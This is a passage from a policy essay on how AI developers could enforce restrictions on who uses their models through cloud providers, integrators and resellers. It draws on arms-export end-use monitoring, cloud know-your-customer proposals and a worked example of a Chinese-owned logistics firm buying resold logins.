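Chinese authorities are better placed to do so, and they appear to have acted in the summer of 2026. On 4 August The Epoch Times' *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026) reported that several transfer stations had recently stopped or reduced their connections to GPT and Claude. In screenshots of a group chat that circulated online, one operator said that police in Hangzhou had summoned and disciplined him and set a deadline for removing platforms without a business licence. The Epoch Times strongly opposes the Chinese government, and its account of the police action relies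 on one unidentified person. But several services withdrew at about the same time, which makes some official pressure plausible.

If the account is accurate, China was enforcing its own rules on unlicensed AI services, and Anthropic benefited. Arms exporters seldom benefit this way, because the importing country's government often wants the weapons.

In late October the Chinese business site TMTPost reported the end of easy profits from reselling access in *倒卖Token暴利终结，AI中转站还剩几种活法？*. Police pressure or Anthropic's account closures could explain this, but so could competition from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and other Chinese developers, which were starting to sell discounted access to their own models on shopping sites. Cheaper alternatives or too many resellers can reduce profits even if the number of people using Claude in China is still growing. The Information's report from the same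 month described an active market.

### The unknown share of unauthorised use

None of these reports shows what share of any model's use is unauthorised. For the Alibaba campaign, Anthropic gave the number of exchanges it attributed to the operators but not the total for all customers. The campaign's 640,000 exchanges would have been about 1.3 percent of the total if Claude handled 50 million exchanges a day, and 0.13 percent if it handled 500 million. Both totals are invented for illustration, and neither percentage would include campaigns that Anthropic didn't detect.

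Counting accounts doesn't show how many restricted customers use a model, because one reseller's account can serve hundreds of people, some of them in countries where they could have bought Claude openly, and one laboratory can use thousands of accounts. An ordinary-looking business account may also belong to a shell company, and a developer that doesn't recognise this will count the account's traffic as authorised.

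Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring how common the use of unauthorised services is. They began with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects with public code that used commercial language models. Of these, 21 (23 percent) used at least one unauthorised service, a high proportion for people who publish their code under their own names. But the figure counts projects rather than requests, covers only academic researchers, and predates Anthropic's ownership rule, so it doesn't show how common unauthorised use is among companies today.

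## Which arms-export practices would work for AI models

End-use monitoring could work better for AI models than it has for weapons, mainly because an unauthorised reseller that really supplies Claude has to forward every request to a server that Anthropic or a cloud provider controls. A rifle dealer can resell a weapon without contacting the manufacturer again.

### The argument for transfer

Arms monitoring fails mainly because the exporter can no longer track the item. Hosted access keeps an AI model on known servers, so the seller can monitor its use continuously, while arms inspectors can only make spot checks. The seller can also withdraw access from a user who breaks the rules.

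Egan and Heim (2023) argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that chips rented through the cloud are easier to control than exported chips. Nobody can recall an exported chip or control its use, but a cloud provider can end a customer's access and already tracks how much computing each customer does for billing. They wrote about customers who train models and left the use of finished models for later work. The argument is in one respect stronger for finished models that a provider hosts, because a customer who uses a hosted model receives only its outputs, while one who trains a model on rented chips can take the weights elsewhere.

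The argument's first step is only partly true. Microsoft and SAP had data that could have exposed many of their forbidden customers, but they didn't use it. The State Department often had no record of what its investigators had concluded. This objection is weaker for rules a computer can test, because servers can apply them automatically. AWS's servers, for example, reject Fable requests from customers who haven't allowed data storage. But a person still has to find out who owns a suspicious company.

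The first of four objections to the other two steps is that the company that holds the logs may not be the one that made the rule. On Bedrock, AWS holds the prompts, but the ban on Chinese-owned companies is Anthropic's. The best reply is that the developer could require the cloud provider to run the check and report only the accounts that fail, since the developer needs the result more than the prompts. This looks feasible because cloud providers already scan traffic for abuse, but it wouldn't connect the accounts of a customer that uses several clouds.

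Another objection is that an account doesn't identify the person using it. But somebody further down the chain often knows who the user is. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes an internal gateway at a financial-services company. Employees log in to the gateway, which checks their current position in the company, adds the model vendor's credential and forwards the request. Employees never see that credential, and the vendor needn't know who they are, but the company can attribute each request to a person or a registered program. A company in this position could send the developer a code for each user, which Anthropic's direct interface already allows.

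Relying on an intermediary's records works only if the intermediary is honest and the records are complete. The gateway blocks requests if its access controls fail, but lets them through if its monitoring fails. The company has good reason to prefer this, since its staff can keep working when logging breaks. A developer that relied on those logs to enforce its restrictions would want requests blocked whenever monitoring failed.

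Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of controlling models in use, such as account checks, rate limits and suspension, against different adversaries. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against a state. Against a dishonest deployer, a category that includes integrators, the numbers were nine, two and none at the same three resource levels. These ratings are one author's judgements rather than test results, but they matter for resale because the intermediary is often the party that breaks the rules. The zero is less of a concern for hosted access, because Ansari reasons that a state could run the model on its own machines, which a reseller of Claude can't do without the weights.

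The next objection is that lawful and forbidden uses can look alike. A Chinese-owned company that reviews contracts sends much the same prompts as any other company that does so. Even when the use itself is forbidden, automated checks produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts are misusing a model, and a check flags 90 percent of them along with 1 percent of the honest accounts. It would flag 90 accounts that are misusing the model and 999 that are not.

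Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals. A suspicious prompt and a sudden rise in computing use might together justify checking the logs, unless the activity fits a verified customer's known business. This is a reasonable answer for hacking or weapons research, though they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Combining signals doesn't help with the ownership rule, because the contract reviewer's prompts contain nothing suspicious.

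Finally, nobody can recall a model's answers. Cutting off access still helps when the harm builds up over time. If the alleged 45-day Alibaba distillation campaign ran at an even rate, stopping it after ten days would have limited the loss to 6.4 million exchanges instead of 28.8 million. But if a user needs only one answer, such as working code for a cyberattack, closing the account afterward is too late, so the developer has to refuse the request or the customer beforehand.

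The argument therefore holds best when the user needs continued access and the forbidden conduct leaves a trace visible to a company that wants to enforce the rule. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Close monitoring of a registered account can fail in the same way if the account holder hasn't declared the real user.

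### Checks before the sale

In an end-user declaration for a model, the customer would give its legal name, its majority owners, and where and why it would use the model. The developer would write the questions, and the cloud provider would keep the account inactive until the customer answered them. An integrator can't answer for customers it doesn't have yet, so it would have to ask each organisation that received logins the same questions.

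Waiting for approval can burden honest users more than filling out the form. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes a request process at Fontys, a Dutch university, for a costly model hosted in the United States. Applicants had to explain in writing which problem required that model, and "I need advanced reasoning" wasn't specific enough. The university usually replied in three to five business days and approved most requests. It wanted people to understand the privacy risks and the price, so its approval rate doesn't show how well a declaration detects liars. A bank negotiating a yearly contract could easily wait five days, but a programmer who wants to try a tool that afternoon would probably choose a different tool.

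Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to checking a customer's declared use against its known line of business, because a front company can choose a business that explains its purchases. The declaration is more useful later if it proves false, because it gives the seller a clear reason to close the account.

A shared watch list would let sellers learn from one another's refusals. Developers would add the companies and payment details behind accounts they had closed, and cloud providers and integrators would search the list before opening new accounts. Each entry should record the reason and the evidence, because sellers have different rules and should not have to adopt one another's. For example, OpenAI has sold to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that Anthropic would refuse. The list also needs an appeals process, since an innocent company with a name similar to a listed one could lose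 access everywhere at once.

Private set intersection, a technique that Egan and Heim mention, would let two companies find the customers on both their lists without revealing the rest. It would limit the exposure of honest customers' data but, like any check against a list, would miss a newly registered company.

Consent before resale requires permission for each sale, as when a government asks Washington for permission to pass on American missiles. For an AI model, the integrator would have to wait for the developer to answer each request, and the cloud provider would activate the new user only after the developer approved. For a subscription that costs $30 a month, the review could cost more than the sale earns. The practice makes sense for Mythos, where the developer already approves each customer, and for any customer that wants to give outsiders direct use of the model.

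For ordinary subscriptions, the developer can approve the dealer instead and let it choose its customers. Anthropic already does this for resellers on Bedrock. Approval should depend on both who owns the dealer and how it checks its customers. The developer would set the standard, the cloud provider would give resale terms only to approved companies, and the integrator would use only those companies. An approved dealer can still become careless, so the developer has to review some of its work later.

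### Controls that continue after the sale

Of all the inspection practices, targeted checks benefit most from hosted access. A Blue Lantern officer may need months to get an answer from a foreign ministry, whereas a cloud provider can search for an unusual pattern every night. The developer would specify the warning signs, the cloud provider would run the search, and the integrator would identify the user behind a flagged code within a fixed time. The seller should also check some accounts at random to find violations that the warning signs miss and estimate how common they are. Given the number of false alarms, a flag should lead to a question before a suspension, unless the suspected use could cause immediate serious harm.

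A flow-down clause would have to require more of integrators than Anthropic's commercial terms do. The integrator would have to copy the developer's restrictions into its own contracts, keep a record of its business customers and let the developer enforce the terms against resellers. The clause would also have to include audit rights, because a dishonest reseller can sign it and ignore it. The cloud provider would have to accept the same duties for the resellers it appoints.

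Audits are expensive, and the US Defense Department suspended its certification requirement partly because there weren't enough assessors. Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited private auditors check whether chip exporters really investigated their customers, though no accreditation system exists yet. They rate these audits as only moderately effective because a company trying to avoid scrutiny could fail to report the customers that would trigger a review. An auditor of AI resellers could reduce this problem by comparing a reseller's customer list with its login accounts and payments.

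The arms trade has no good equivalent to withdrawing access to a model. The integrator would have to block a single customer's code when the developer asked, so that its other customers kept their access, and the cloud provider would act if the integrator refused. Customers cut off by mistake also need a quick way to appeal, especially hospitals or banks that depend on the tool.

### Verdicts on each practice

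Nobody has tested most of these practices on AI resale, so the verdicts in the table rest mainly on how they have worked for weapons, chips and ordinary software.

| Practice | Restriction on who | Restriction on where | Restriction on what for |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| End-user declaration | Helps: honest barred companies reveal themselves | Weak: users can move or log in from elsewhere | Weak alone, but later use may contradict it |
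| Shared watch list | Helps against known companies, not new fronts | Weak | Helps against repeat offenders |
| Consent before resale | Strong for a few sensitive sales, impractical for cheap subscriptions | Helps: consent can name a territory | Helps if the buyer's plans are specific |
| Approval of dealers | Helps if the dealer investigates owners | Helps: the dealer can agree to sell in one country | Weak: the dealer rarely sees the use |
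| Targeted checks after sale | Helps if payments or logins point to a hidden owner | Strong against careless users, weak against VPNs | Strong if someone can read the prompts and the misuse is recognisable |
| Flow-down with a right of audit | Strong if it reaches the seller that meets the user | Helps | Helps: the last user at least agrees to the limit |
| Withdrawal of access | Strong once someone identifies the user | Strong once someone finds the location | Strong against continuing misuse, useless for answers already given |

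Checks before the sale are most useful for enforcing restrictions on who may use a model, because a customer's ownership is usually documented before it sends its first prompt. Restrictions on what the model may be used for are where monitoring helps most.

### One sale through four tiers

Suppose a developer bars any company with a majority owner headquartered in China from using its model. The developer supplies the model to a cloud provider (the first tier). An integrator (the second tier) uses the cloud service to build a contract-review tool for 5,000 users. A Singapore reseller (the third tier) sells the tool to 300 companies. One of them, a logistics firm, buys 40 logins. A Chinese retailer owns 60 percent of the firm through a holding company in another country.

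If the integrator's and reseller's contracts don't include the ownership rule, the sale looks normal to everyone. The reseller is supplying a locally registered logistics firm that isn't under sanctions. The firm hasn't lied, because nobody has asked who owns it, and the developer doesn't know it exists. The flow-down clause therefore has to come first, since it gives the reseller a reason to ask about ownership.

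If the firm then answers truthfully, the reseller refuses the sale before the firm sends any prompts. The table assumes instead that the firm wants to hide its owner.

| Practice | Step at which it could catch the sale | How the firm could get past it | Cost to honest customers |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Declaration | Sign-up with the reseller | Name the holding company as owner and omit the retailer | About five minutes each |
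| Shared watch list | Sign-up, if another seller has refused the firm | Buy through a new company | Delays for customers with similar names |
| Consent before resale | The developer's review, before the logins work | Rely on the developer to stop at the holding company | All 299 wait for an answer |
| Approval of dealers | Before the reseller makes any sales, if its ownership checks are poor | Find an approved reseller that has become careless | Fewer sellers to choose from |
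| Targeted check | The integrator's login and payment records | Use a VPN and pay from a local account | Questions for the few it flags by mistake |
| Flow-down with audit | The auditor's review of the reseller's files | Hope the auditor picks other files | The auditor sees some of their records |
| Withdrawal | The integrator's login system, after another check has identified the firm | Subscribe again under another name | None, if the integrator can block only the firm's 40 logins |

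The reseller could catch the logistics firm by tracing who owns the holding company. If each search took 20 minutes, checking all 300 customers would take 100 hours. If the reseller checked only customers with at least 20 logins, and there were 60 of them, the work would take 20 hours and still include the firm. But if the firm knew the limit, it could place three smaller orders through different companies to stay below it.

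An auditor who opened 30 of a reseller's 300 customer files at random would have a 10 percent chance of picking the file of a single barred company. If five barred companies had subscribed, the chance of picking at least one of their files would be about 41 percent. An audit this size is therefore better at finding a reseller with many barred customers than at finding one hidden subsidiary.

The prompts might help a little. They could include contracts that repeatedly name the Chinese retailer, which an automated search would find. The search would also find contracts from the retailer's honest suppliers and their lawyers, so a match could justify a question about ownership but not a suspension.

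A dishonest reseller could defeat many of these checks by recording an invented customer. The integrator can still act if it runs the logins itself, because it then sees the users' email domains and network addresses directly. If all 40 users have email addresses at the retailer's domain, the integrator has a good reason to investigate. For this sale, the most useful combination at modest cost would be to put the ownership rule in every contract, check who owns the larger customers, and have an integrator that checks its own login records and can block a single customer.

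Those checks might catch more sales together than any one alone, but the benefit depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If the ownership search and the login check each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing the firm, together they would have a 75 percent chance. A firm careful enough to hide its owner may also be careful about its logins, so the combined chance would probably be lower.

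### Copies of the weights

Model weights are the closest equivalent to a shipped weapon because the developer can't monitor or switch off a copy on a customer's own machines. But an inventory won't reveal that the customer has given someone else a copy.

The strongest control is deciding who receives a model's weights before they are delivered. A developer can deliver weights only to a few cloud providers and give everyone else hosted access. It should approve each recipient, inspect the security of the recipient's servers, and require its consent before the recipient sends the weights to another company or country. Inspections can show whether the weights are stored securely, as they do for missiles, but not how many copies exist.

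Safeguards trained into the model offer little protection, because someone who holds the weights can retrain it. Ansari notes that controls outside the model, such as separate filters and account suspension, can still work after retraining if the model runs on a provider's platform. They don't apply when the holder runs the model on its own servers.

Secure hardware may eventually restore some control. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that can prove cryptographically which program it is running. A developer could require customers to run the model only in such an environment and could regularly request this proof. Ansari estimates that cloud companies could adapt the hardware to provide it within two or three years, but rates it as only partial protection against a state, which might compromise the keys behind the proof. The proof also wouldn't reveal a second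 copy of the model running on ordinary hardware.

If the developer has published the weights, none of the seven practices can restrict who uses them, because there is no sale at which to ask for a declaration and no account to close. Governments could still restrict the chips needed to run large models, but those controls do little to limit the use of models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

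### Proposals for customer checks by cloud providers

Most published proposals concern companies that rent large amounts of computing power rather than users of finished models. Egan and Heim would apply know-your-customer checks only to customers using about as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of 2023. One of these, GPT-4, cost an estimated $50 million to train.

Above that threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and check their details against government registers. Under the American definition that Egan and Heim cite, a beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 percent of it, so providers would look for smaller stakes than Anthropic's majority rule covers. Customers would state their purpose and, where relevant, providers would investigate companies that sublet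 the computing power. Providers would also monitor changes in use, keep records, and report customers that matched a government list of high-risk characteristics.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal that cloud providers identify their foreign customers was closer to a general duty. According to a legal summary on Longterm Wiki, the proposal would also have required providers and their foreign resellers to report and keep records. ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* adds that providers would have had to determine whether foreigners were using American data centres to train AI models.

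In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining customer checks with a worldwide register of chips so that governments could pause the training of dangerous models, a much larger aim than stopping resale. Avellar and Grunewald propose that, if the government limits how much computing cloud providers may supply, the providers report each large customer's total computing twice a year.

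The US government has since adopted an ownership test. Its November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to certain foreign-owned companies. According to Morrison Foerster, these are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The logistics firm in the example has a Chinese majority owner, but its 40 logins would hardly amount to significant computing, so the developer would probably still have to rely on its contracts.

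### Objections to the proposals

Checking how much computing customers use raises fewer privacy problems than checking their prompts. Egan and Heim argue that providers can apply their proposed computing threshold using billing records, without looking at customers' data. Billing records aren't enough to enforce restrictions on what a customer does with a finished model. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and finds it unresolved whether existing privacy laws would allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement needs. Even identity checks are contested. Goemans and colleagues cite a think tank's objection that know-your-customer rules for the cloud would conflict with privacy law. A seller can reduce the conflict by checking companies rather than individual employees, and by reading prompts only when other evidence justifies it.

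Rules that covered everyone could be expensive. Egan and Heim report that American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Their high threshold would exempt nearly all cloud customers, but also the logistics firm and most other users of resold models. A low threshold would catch more of these users but require checks on many more honest companies. The banks' experience also suggests that a rule needs penalties. Few banks obeyed American reporting rules until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, after which reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive.

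Customers can avoid a threshold by dividing their orders among providers. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers identity checks straightforward for one provider but warns that a refused customer can split its computing among several. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, but a customer that divided the full amount equally among three providers would reach only 33 percent at each and trigger neither warning. They argue that splitting is inconvenient because developers prefer to train a large model on one connected group of chips. Someone using a finished model doesn't have this difficulty, since each prompt can go to a different provider.

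Providers could exchange information to catch this, but they are competitors, and American antitrust law may limit what they can share. Egan and Heim point out that US authorities have said properly designed exchanges about cyber threats are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Egan and Heim want similar guidance on sharing information about cloud customers. A watch list limited to evidence of specific violations would be easier to defend than one that let sellers agree on whom to refuse.

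Strict checks could also favour large companies. A start-up may have no compliance staff, and a small reseller may lose its business if developers approve only a few big ones. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists fragmentation, exclusion and capture as consequences of treating access to the best models as a security matter. Developers could address part of this concern by publishing their criteria and giving rejected companies reasons and a deadline for appeals. They could also require more from a reseller with thousands of customers than from an integrator with ten.

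Some customers will switch to other providers or to open-weight models. Egan and Heim expect that if the United States acted alone, privacy-conscious customers might move to providers in countries with looser rules, so they recommend common international standards. Even if cloud providers shared a common standard, a barred company could still run an open-weight model itself. Goemans and colleagues report that one such model, DeepSeek-V3.2, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using more computing power per question. The logistics firm could probably review its contracts with an open-weight model and lose little. Someone who needed the best available model for finding software flaws would lose more, so developers have better reason to impose burdensome checks on that use than on contract review.
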